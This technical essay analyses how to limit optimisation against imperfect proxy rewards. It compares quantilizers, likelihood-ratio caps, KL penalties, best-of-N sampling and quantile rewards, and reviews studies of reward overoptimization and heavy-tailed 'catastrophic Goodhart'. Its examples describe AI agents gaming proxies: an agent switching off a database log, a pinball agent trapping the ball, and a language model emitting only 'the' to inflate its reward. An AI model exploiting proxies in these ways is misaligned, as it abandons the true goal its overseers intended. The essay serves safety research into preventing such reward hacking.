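| Action | Proxy reward | Reference | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | KL-penalised, β = 1.565 | Best of 10 |
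|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the query alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Add an index | 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.106 |
| Rewrite the query | 6 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.334 | 0.491 |
| Cache the results | 7 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.169 | 0.306 |
| Switch off the log | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.287 | 0.096 |
| *Average proxy reward* | | 2.48 | 6.80 | 6.80 | 6.47 |
| *Largest ratio* | | 1 | 10 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
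| *KL (nats)* | | 0 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 1.30 |

The proof of the quantilizer's guarantee takes one line. No action has more than 1/q times its reference probability, so

E_P[C] = Σ P(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ (Q(a)/q)·C(a) = E_Q[C]/q

The inequality requires only that the cost be nonnegative. The proxy reward doesn't appear in it, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is.

The bound also holds for indirect harms. MIRI considers the objection that a system told to find a good enough solution might build an unrestrained optimizer to do the job. A quantilizer might do this too, but at most 1/q times as often as human engineers do. Having many trivially different versions of a harmful plan doesn't make the plan more likely either, because the cutoff depends on total probability under the reference distribution, not the number of actions.

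### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Suppose a policy's probability for some action, P(a), is more than 1/q times the reference probability, Q(a). An adversary can set the harm to 1/Q(a) for that action and zero for every other. The reference's average harm is then exactly 1, while the policy's is P(a)/Q(a), which is more than 1/q. So a policy must keep every ratio at or below 1/q to guarantee at most 1/q times the reference's average harm, however harm is assigned to actions. Among policies that do this, the q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, because it gives the actions with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows.

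In the database example, the adversary would assign a harm of 100 to each time the log is turned off. The quantilizer's expected harm is then 10 and the KL-penalised policy's is 28.7, even though both earn the same proxy reward and the KL-penalised policy is closer to the reference in KL.

A limit on KL or chi-square divergence can't give the same guarantee as a cap on the likelihood ratio, because either one lets the ratio grow without bound as actions get rarer, and the adversary would put all the harm on those rare actions.

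The same reasoning shows how to choose q. Let k be the highest average cost the reference could plausibly have, in units of proxy reward. The value a quantilizer can guarantee is

E_P[r] − k/q

Raising q helps as long as the next action on the list has a proxy reward above the current guaranteed value. With k = 0.2, the best q in the example is 0.2. That quantilizer uses only the top three actions and guarantees 5.4, compared with 2.28 for copying the engineers. With k = 1, the best q is 0.5. With k = 0.01, it is 0.01, so the quantilizer always switches off the log, because we can then infer from the engineers' record that this costs at most 1. With k = 3, every quantilizer's guaranteed value is negative, so an agent that can do nothing at zero cost should do nothing.

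Taylor derived the same policy by instead treating the proxy as an estimate of the true value, with an average error of at most k under the reference distribution. An adversary gains nothing by making an action better than its estimate, so it uses all the error to make actions worse, which leads to the same problem as above.

### From the KL penalty to the cap

As noted earlier, a penalty on Rényi divergence produces the exponential policy at order 1 and a quantilizer at infinite order. The agent that jessicata considers maximises

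E_P[r] − γ · D_α(P‖Q)

where D_α is the divergence of order α and γ is a positive price. Orders between 1 and infinity give policies in between. The order makes a large difference even at a fixed price. With γ = 1.5, the agent in the database example switches off the log 31% of the time at order 1. At infinite order it becomes a quantilizer with q = 0.2 and does so 5% of the time.

Below order 1, the family moves towards plain maximisation. At order 0, the penalty is zero for any policy that gives some probability to every action the reference might take. An agent could therefore take its favourite action 99.9% of the time and follow the reference otherwise, without any penalty.

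The infinite-order penalty produces a quantilizer, but it doesn't scale correctly with worst-case harm. That harm is proportional to the largest ratio, whereas the penalty is proportional to the ratio's logarithm. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 therefore increases the penalty by the same amount as raising it from 1 to 10, although it adds ten times as much potential harm. A designer with an estimate of k does better to choose q from the formula for guaranteed value.

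### When hidden effects can also be good

Taylor's guarantee covers only hidden harms. Carey asks what happens if actions can also have hidden benefits. In his "robust reward problem", true performance is the proxy reward plus an implicit reward that the designer never specified. The designer knows that the implicit reward averages at least −k under the demonstrations, and may know a limit on how good or how bad it can be.

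If the implicit reward can't exceed some c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The amount by which an action's implicit reward falls short of c is a nonnegative cost, and it averages at most c + k under the reference. A quantilizer therefore guarantees

E_P[r] + c − (c + k)/q

Taylor's case is c = 0. Even small hidden benefits weaken the result. In the database example with k = 0.2, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 point raises the best q from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the guaranteed value from 5.4 to 3.56.

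Suppose instead that hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit has none. Then either imitation or full optimization always does at least as well as quantilizing. If no action can do more than 3 points of hidden harm, full optimization, which always switches off the log, guarantees 10 − 3 = 7, and imitation, which copies the engineers, guarantees 2.28. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees only 3.4, because an adversary can attach the full 3 points of harm to every action the quantilizer uses and balance the engineers' average with hidden benefits on the actions it never takes. If hidden harm can reach 20 points, copying the engineers is best.

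Carey's proof for this case supports the claim that no policy's guarantee exceeds the larger of the optimizer's and the imitator's, which is enough for his conclusion. But he states the theorem more strongly, claiming that no policy's guarantee exceeds either of them. This is false when the two differ, because the larger guarantee exceeds the smaller.

If actions can be arbitrarily harmful or beneficial, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the reference does and another less often. An adversary can make the first action harmful and the second beneficial, in proportions that leave the reference's average harm unchanged, and then scale both up so that the policy's expected harm grows without limit.

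The case for the cap therefore depends on whether ordinary human actions have large hidden benefits. MIRI notes that a quantilizer performs poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Taylor worries about butterfly effects. If a routine decision is about as likely to prevent a distant disaster as to cause one, human decisions may be harmless on balance even though their expected harm, which leaves out the benefits, is enormous. A quantilizer could keep or multiply those harms and lose the benefits that offset them, so its guarantee would be true but of little use. The assumption that ordinary actions lack large hidden benefits is more believable for narrow tasks, such as speeding up a query, than for an agent free to act anywhere in the economy.

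### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a strong optimizer can exploit.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True goal | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned over and fell |
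| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

(The Hopper total is uncertain. Carey gives 3,835, but the two parts he lists, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735.)

He built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward. He tested values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs each, and compared the results with those of a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

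The quantilizers beat the optimizer on the true goal in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous.

The results also don't match the theory. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the conditions of the quantilizer's guarantee, because its hidden term can only lower the score, but the best result came from Hopper. Small samples may explain part of this. The top hundredth of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is too few for a network to learn much from.

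The trained networks were not exact quantilizers either. In Hopper, the human players pushed each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, but the network applied the average of its predicted movements. It could therefore make movements that no player made, and the ratio cap does not bound the harm from those. The experiments show that imitating good demonstrations is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but none of them tested the worst-case bound.

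### Armstrong's objections

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a quantilizer can fail even when the proxy is fairly good. In the hopeful case, many actions have low proxy reward and low hidden cost, fewer have high reward and low cost, and a very small tail has the highest reward and an enormous cost. The quantilizer mostly picks from the mediocre first group if q is too large, and only from the costly tail if q is too small. A good value lies somewhere in between, but the designer can't find it because the costs are hidden. No good value exists if every action with a high proxy reward has a high cost, which Armstrong regards as a sign of a terrible proxy.

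If the reference's average cost k is small, harmful actions must be either very unlikely under the reference or only moderately harmful, and the guarantee's bound of k/q limits how much harm a small q can cause. A designer who has an estimate of k can choose q without knowing the individual costs. But the bound doesn't ensure that the resulting quantilizer is useful, and a designer who underestimates k will choose a q that is too small.

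Armstrong also suggested a rule that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward is within some percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions but, as he noted, is more likely to pick an action from the harmful tail. It also does not cap the likelihood ratio. In the database example, only switching off the log comes within 20% of the maximum, so the rule would always choose it, giving a likelihood ratio of 100.

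His more constructive suggestion is to arrange the task so that safe and effective actions exist. For example, if an agent is asked to make one paperclip, has steel and simple tools, and gets no reward for making more, it probably has many harmless ways to succeed. Most of the top-scoring actions would then be safe. People would still have to judge correctly that such actions exist.

### Enforcing a cap by sampling

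Best-of-N sampling, a very common way of using language models, already caps the likelihood ratio. It draws N outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last revised in 2024, therefore understates the quantilizer's practical relevance by describing it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

An output can win only if it is among the N draws. Each draw is a particular output a with probability Q(a), so the probability that a appears at all is at most N·Q(a). Hence

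P(a) ≤ N · Q(a)

Best-of-10 therefore does at most ten times the reference's expected harm, the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer. The argument holds for any rule that picks one of the N draws, even one that always picks the most harmful.

The KL and chi-square divergences of best-of-N follow from a similar argument. Suppose no two outputs tie and each one is individually very unlikely. If an output scores higher than a fraction u of the reference, its ratio is N·u^(N−1), because it could be any of the N draws and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Averaging over u gives

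KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

chi-square = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1)

For N = 10, the formulas give a KL divergence of 1.40 nats and a chi-square divergence of 4.26. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the result to more realistic rewards and to other divergences, including chi-square. In the database example, which has only five actions, the true values are 1.30 nats for KL and 3.90 for chi-square.

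The KL divergence bounds the probability of a rare catastrophe much more loosely than the likelihood ratio does. For the catastrophe with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference distribution, a KL of 1.40 nats alone would allow a probability of 13% under the policy, whereas best-of-10's ratio cap of 10 allows at most one in 100,000.

As N grows, the cap weakens, and actual performance can eventually fall if the proxy is imperfect. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines ε² as the proxy's average squared error under the reference. Squared error is never negative, so the cap limits its average under best-of-N to at most N·ε². The average size of the error is therefore at most √N·ε. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can lose this much true reward, up to logarithmic factors, compared with a good alternative policy. In one of their tests,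 on GSM8K grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose with N at first and later fell.

They also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when compared only with policies whose largest ratio is modest. They object that a good policy may have an enormous ratio on a few outputs but a moderate average ratio, in which case best-of-N falls short of it, so they prefer a method based on chi-square.

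Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute that conclusion. They judge a policy by its win rate, which is how often its output is truly better than a draw from the reference. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal on that measure, up to a logarithmic factor. They agree that it suffers from reward hacking when N is too large. The fix they propose is a quantilizer, although they don't cite Taylor.

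The fix penalises only the part of a policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference's. The penalty per unit of excess probability equals the highest reward the proxy can give, so moving probability past the limit never produces a net gain. There is no penalty below the limit. The best policy therefore raises the highest-scoring outputs to the limit, which makes it the reference distribution restricted to its top 1/M by proxy reward.

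To approximate this policy, a system draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks at random from the best 100. Extra draws make the ranking more accurate without raising the cap. An output must be drawn to be returned, and each of the N draws has at most an M/N chance of being returned, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds M. The win rate under the proxy is within 1/N of the exact quantilizer's. For M = 10, the exact quantilizer's win rate is 95%, compared with about 91% for best-of-10.

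Win rate is a weak measure of safety because a catastrophic answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a proxy with a small error in pairwise comparisons can still lead to large losses in expected reward. But their sampling method keeps the likelihood ratio at or below M however success is measured, so Taylor's guarantee applies to it unchanged.

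Other rules for choosing among the draws also cap the ratio. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces always choosing the top draw with a random choice that favours higher rewards. The ratio still can't exceed N, even though suitable settings bring the policy close to the exact KL-penalised optimum, which has no such limit.

### Capping a policy that training has already changed

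Best-of-N needs N draws for every output, which takes a lot of compute when N is large. It also can't use anything a model has learned since the reference was fixed. The alternative is to train a new policy T and filter its outputs. The filter draws an action from T, accepts it with probability min(1, B·Q(a)/T(a)) for some threshold B, and otherwise draws again. The probability of each accepted action is then proportional to min(T(a), B·Q(a)).

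Because of the rescaling, the final ratio can be as high as B/A, where A is the fraction of all proposals the filter accepts. In the database example with B = 10, the filter accepts 81% of the KL-penalised policy's proposals, and the agent still switches off the log at 12.3 times the reference rate. To cap the final ratio at 10, the designer has to set B to about 7.9.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling of this kind and shows how to set the threshold from data. The user states a tolerable average loss. The method then reweights losses recorded under the safe policy to estimate the average loss at each threshold. It picks the most permissive threshold for which the estimate, plus an allowance for the limited sample, is tolerable both there and at every stricter threshold. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits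 even improved results, because the system ran fewer tests on designs that couldn't work.

This guarantees a limit on the average loss itself, whereas Taylor's bound is a multiple of an unknown cost. But the loss must be bounded, and someone must have thought to measure it. Every other harm is limited only by the ordinary ratio bound, with the threshold set by the measured loss.

### Checking a trained network

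Some developers avoid repeated sampling by training a network to imitate best-of-N outputs, and others might train with a penalty on the largest ratio. In both cases the trained network's own ratios matter, and their maximum is hard to check. For a language model, calculating the ratio for a given output is easy, because both the network and the reference model assign a probability to every token. But finding the output with the largest ratio would mean searching through all possible outputs.

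jessicata's proposal was to draw actions from the policy and use the largest ratio among them. This misses whatever the sample misses. Suppose the reference produces some dangerous output once in 100 million tries and the trained policy produces it once in 100,000. The ratio is 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 outputs from the policy has a 90% chance of not containing it.

A clean sample still provides some assurance. If none of 10,000 independent outputs has a ratio above 10, a designer can be 95% confident that the policy exceeds that ratio less than about 3 times in 10,000. The probability of any catastrophe is then at most ten times its probability under the reference, plus 0.0003. For a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, an enforced cap of 10 would limit the policy's probability to 0.00001, and the added 0.0003 is thirty times that limit. Reducing the added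 term to 0.00001 takes about 300,000 outputs with none above the ratio, and the result covers only the kinds of prompt that the designer tested.

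## The case for the KL penalty, and where heavy tails break it

A large part of the case for the KL penalty is that KL divergence from the reference is much easier to measure than a trained network's largest likelihood ratio. KL is easier to measure because it is an average over outputs, but averaging also makes it a weak guard against rare disasters.

### Why KL suits training

KL is the policy's average of log(P/Q), so a developer can estimate it by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging their log-ratios. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the log-ratio is also a sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation, which charges each token

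β · (log P(token | text so far) − log Q(token | text so far))

and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. The charges sum, on average, to β times the KL of the whole response, so the penalty falls on the particular tokens that moved away from the reference. The largest ratio has no such breakdown, because it depends on the worst combination of tokens.

Many systems use a less noisy estimate, which John Schulman proposed in 2020. If x is Q/P for a sampled token, the estimate is x − log x − 1. It is never negative, and its average is still the KL because x averages 1 under the policy. The average equals the KL only if the samples come from the current policy, but in practice they often come from a slightly older version. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, removes the resulting bias by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under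 the current policy to its probability under the older one.

KL is easy to estimate because rare outputs hardly affect it. Suppose a policy produces some output once in 100,000 tries and the reference produces it once in 100 billion. A sample that misses this output makes the KL estimate too low by only 0.00014 nats, but a chi-square estimate too low by 10. A developer can therefore estimate the KL accurately without having seen the output that matters for worst-case harm.

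### Light-tailed harm

A KL limit works well for ordinary losses of quality. Suppose the harm varies across the reference's outputs roughly as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exponential bound for a KL ball then says that a policy within K nats satisfies, for every positive t,

E_P[C] − E_Q[C] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the same inequality for gains in reward. A KL limit of 2.30 nats lets the policy add at most 2.15 standard deviations of harm. A ratio cap of 10 allows 1.75, so the KL limit is only slightly looser here.

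The bound extends to any cost whose exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal distribution, which includes any cost between 0 and 1. But light tails guarantee only that the worst case is finite. For example, the one-in-a-million catastrophe has a cost of 0 or 1, and a policy within a KL limit of 2.30 nats can still cause it with a probability of 20%. The case for KL is strongest for harms that are light-tailed and common enough that their size matters more than their rarity.

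*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a more general argument for staying close to a baseline. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy containing too little information about the true reward does worse than one that ignores the proxy. But under a mild condition on the baseline policies, for any amount of information, some proxy lets a heavily KL-penalised agent beat the baseline. The result doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or set the penalty.

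### Overoptimization measured against KL

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how true performance changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

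The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are positive coefficients that depend on the method and the proxy model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models, and proxies with more training data, gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

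These curves helped establish KL as the standard measure of how hard a system has optimised a proxy, but two of the paper's other findings weaken that use. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a given KL does not correspond to a fixed amount of optimisation. At a given KL, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that a very small, well-targeted change to a policy can substantially alter its behaviour within a small KL budget.

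Some later methods train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

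√(min(log M, K))

The K part is the normal-distribution bound above. The log M part reflects the limited information in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a policy can do no better, on average, than pick the best of those 2M. The best of n normal draws lies about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. Beyond a KL of about log M, a policy can still raise the proxy, but the data cannot support further real gains. Ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

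In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This is good evidence about average quality, but none of these experiments measured rare, severe harm, which would barely change an average over ordinary prompts.

### How a tiny KL can buy an enormous reward

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward U into true utility V and an error X, so that U = V + X. Their Theorem 1 shows that if U has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The same effect makes heavy-tailed harm unbounded in a KL ball.

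To prove it, we shift the reward so that its average under the reference is zero, and write S(t) for the reference's probability of a reward above t. We pick a number c and a threshold t larger than c, then construct a policy that produces rewards above t with total probability c/t. The policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among outputs with rewards above t, and also among the remaining outputs.

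The policy moves probability c/t − S(t) from outputs at or below t to outputs above t. Outputs above t have an average reward of more than t, and the rest have an average below zero. The average reward therefore rises by more than

(c/t − S(t)) · t = c − t·S(t)

Because the reference's mean is finite, t·S(t) tends to zero as t grows, so the average reward ends up at c or more.

All outputs above t have the same likelihood ratio, and so do all outputs below it, which leaves a KL with two terms:

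KL = (c/t) · log((c/t)/S(t)) + (1 − c/t) · log((1 − c/t)/(1 − S(t)))

The second term vanishes as t grows, because 1 − c/t and 1 − S(t) both approach 1. The first term is at most (c/t) · log(1/S(t)). A heavy tail means that S(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a, so log(1/S(t)) is eventually less than a·t, and the first term is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL tends to zero while the average reward stays at c or above. Choosing a large c and then a much larger t proves the theorem.

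Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a convenient heavy-tailed example. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.73, and S(t) is close to 1.10/t³. The table uses c = 10, but the average reward is 15 in every row because rewards above t average about 1.5t. The last column repeats the construction for an exponential distribution, where the average reward rises by about 10.

| Threshold t | Policy's probability of a reward above t | KL, Student's t (nats) | KL, exponential (nats) |
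|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.150 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0196 | 9.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | 10.00 |

With the exponential distribution, a reward ten times as extreme is so much rarer that aiming for it less often doesn't lower the policy's KL penalty. With the heavy tail, the penalty per unit of reward falls towards zero as the policy aims for more extreme rewards.

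Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, find the same problem with Weibull tails, where the probability of a reward above x is exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, even though every power of such a reward has a finite average. Their example rule picks the largest of n values with probability c/log n and otherwise picks one at random. Always picking the largest would give a KL divergence of at most log n nats, so picking it a fraction c/log n of the time gives at most c. With θ = 1/2, the largest value is about (log n)², so the rule's average reward still grows like c·log n. They also prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for tails of this kind.

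### What happens to true utility

Kwa and colleagues prove five more theorems, which say when optimising the proxy improves true utility.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The quantity has a light tail under the reference | A KL limit bounds its average, and the change in its average tends to zero with the KL |
| 3 | A language model's reward depends only on the finished text and has a heavy tail | A token-by-token policy achieves what Theorem 1 describes |
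| 4 | V and X are light-tailed and independent; V has no upper limit | As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy's average V grows without limit |
| 5 | V and X are independent; X is heavy-tailed and V has a much lighter tail | Among outputs with U above a rising threshold, average V returns to the reference's level |
| 6 | V and X are independent; X has a tail thinner than any exponential; V has no upper limit | Among outputs with U above a rising threshold, average V grows without limit |

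Theorem 3 is needed because a language model outputs tokens, not rewards. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on that response's reward, then derives the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. This introduces no extra KL because responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities.

Together, Theorems 2 and 3 establish what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If V is light-tailed and X makes the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can have a huge proxy reward while its KL tends to zero, and its true utility then tends to the reference's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing. True utility does not collapse, because a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL is tiny. A policy can do unlimited harm at a tiny KL only if the harm itself is heavy-tailed, as in the earlier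 Pareto examples.

The idea behind Theorem 4 is that optimal KL-penalised training multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on V, so V behaves as if training optimised it directly. The theorem as stated is slightly too broad, because it counts exponentially distributed errors as light-tailed. With such errors, exp(X/β) has an infinite mean once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists. Normally distributed errors do not cause this problem.

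Theorems 5 and 6 describe a system that picks at random among outputs above a reward threshold. Such a system is a quantilizer, so a ratio cap does not ensure usefulness when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. A quantilizer with a very small q mostly selects for error and gains almost no true utility, although its harm is still at most 1/q times the reference's.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N, drawing true utility V and error X from various distributions and raising N from 1 to 65,536. V usually varied twice as much as X. With normal errors, true utility rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it usually peaked when N was about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true utility never rose significantly above zero.

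Independence is a strong assumption, but weaker assumptions that seem sufficient can fail. Suppose true utility V follows a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the proxy's error is normal with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise, there is no error. The proxy is then correct on average for every value of V, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet selecting for higher and higher proxy reward picks outputs with V between −1 and 1, so true utility stops improving. Kwa and colleagues say that average true utility approaches 0, but it approaches 1 because the selection favours the top of that range. Their conclusion that true utility does not grow without limit is still correct.

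### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

Pythia's rewards on random tokens looked close to normal, and so did Starling's on Llama's texts. Starling's rewards on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could have come from a tail heavier than exponential. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how heavy a power-law tail is, gave about 0.20 at high values, consistent with a power law with index 5. But the estimate fluctuated at lower values, and it should be steady over a range of thresholds if the tail is a power law. Llama's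 texts are the more relevant test, since nobody uses a random token generator as a reference.

Even 16,000 texts reveal little about the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs that Starling scored highly. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens in directions that the reward model's gradients suggest will raise the score. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. Consider a policy that produces this input 1% of the time and otherwise follows Llama:

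KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

gain in reward = 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026

This is a very inefficient way to use KL. Restricting Llama to its best one in 630,000 texts would produce the same KL and, if rewards are normal, raise its average reward by almost five standard deviations. The 1% policy could match the largest gain a normal distribution allows at 13.35 nats only if its special input scored about 517 standard deviations above average.

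The search did not cover the whole space of token sequences, so a more powerful optimiser might find inputs with much higher scores. A light-tailed reward also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, since heavy tails in V and X could cancel. Kwa and colleagues think this unlikely in practice. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and created heavy tails artificially for their main experiments.

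These tests examine the proxy reward, so they give evidence about whether training against it will help, but not about the tail of C. A reward model for politeness can give normally distributed scores while the damage from the answers it scores, such as the money a reader loses by following them, has a heavy tail.

### How likely is the failure?

Kwa and colleagues note that the policies in Theorem 1 are one family of high-scoring policies, not the unique optimum of KL-penalised training. When the penalty is β·KL, the training process determines which high-scoring policy the system reaches. KL could shrink towards zero, as in catastrophic Goodhart, but they think it more likely that reward and KL both grow, in which case true utility may grow too.

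They consider the failure more likely when engineers hold the KL at a fixed target. They imagine a system with three adjustable quantities: the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the proxy's errors, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the average reward but also increase the KL, so one of the other two quantities must fall to keep the KL on target. If exploits already supply most of the reward, making them less frequent would reduce the reward substantially, whereas lowering the quality of normal answers would reduce it only slightly. The normal answers therefore get worse.

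To test whether this can happen in real training, researchers trained the language model Pythia 1B with a KL target of 0.5. A reward model stood in for true utility, and the proxy reward added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the response contained "the". Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" unusually often. Later, the proxy reward passed a billion and the responses consisted almost entirely of "the". The researchers designed the error to cause problems, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented this result. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find such policies despite a KL target.

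Heavy tails don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, at least if their reward models resembled the open ones. With light-tailed errors independent of true utility, utility should have kept rising, but the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are not independent, because the features that wrongly raise the reward may also make an answer worse. For the same reason, they argue that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

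### Bounding the reward

Kwa and colleagues accept that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound has to apply to each output's reward. Applying a bounded function to the average reward instead makes the problem worse, because once the average is high enough, further reward adds almost nothing to the score and the system can improve it only by reducing KL. The policies from Theorem 1, which combine a huge average reward with almost no KL, are then nearly optimal.

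Bounding the reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with heavy-tailed profits. If clipping gives a huge loss the same reward as a moderate one, the system has no reason to prefer the moderate loss.

A bounded reward gives only a weak guarantee against harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the likelihood ratio between the optimal KL-penalised policy and the reference is exp(r/β)/Z for an output with reward r. Since Z is at least 1, the ratio is at most exp(1/β), which is 22,026 for β = 0.1. It can come close to this limit when nearly all of the reference's outputs score 0 and a few rare ones score 1.

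Replacing each reward with its quantile gives a far better limit. An output's quantile is the fraction of the reference's outputs that score no higher than it does. If ties are negligible, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference, whatever the original rewards looked like. The normalising constant is then

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

and the largest ratio, at u = 1, is

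exp(1/β)/Z = 1 / (β · (1 − exp(−1/β))) ≈ 1/β

With β = 0.1, the limit is 10.0005. Ties can only lower it, because they raise Z. The optimal policy therefore causes at most about ten times the reference's expected harm, which is almost the same guarantee a 0.1-quantilizer gives. The limit holds because an output from the top millionth has a quantile only 0.001 higher than one from the top thousandth, so the policy gives outputs with extreme rewards almost no extra probability.

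In the earlier database example, engineers switch off the transaction log 1% of the time, and a KL-penalised policy trained on the raw scores did so 28.7% of the time. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy switches it off 5.5% of the time. Its average proxy reward is 5.86, compared with 6.80 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) derive this formula for Z in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They introduced quantile rewards because Z is normally too hard to calculate, and knowing it lets them train on individual scored outputs instead of pairs. The ratio limit follows directly from their formula. It is also consistent with their description of the optimal policy as close to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which would cap the ratio at 11 for β = 0.1. If the reward is the logarithm of the quantile, the match with best-of-N is exact.

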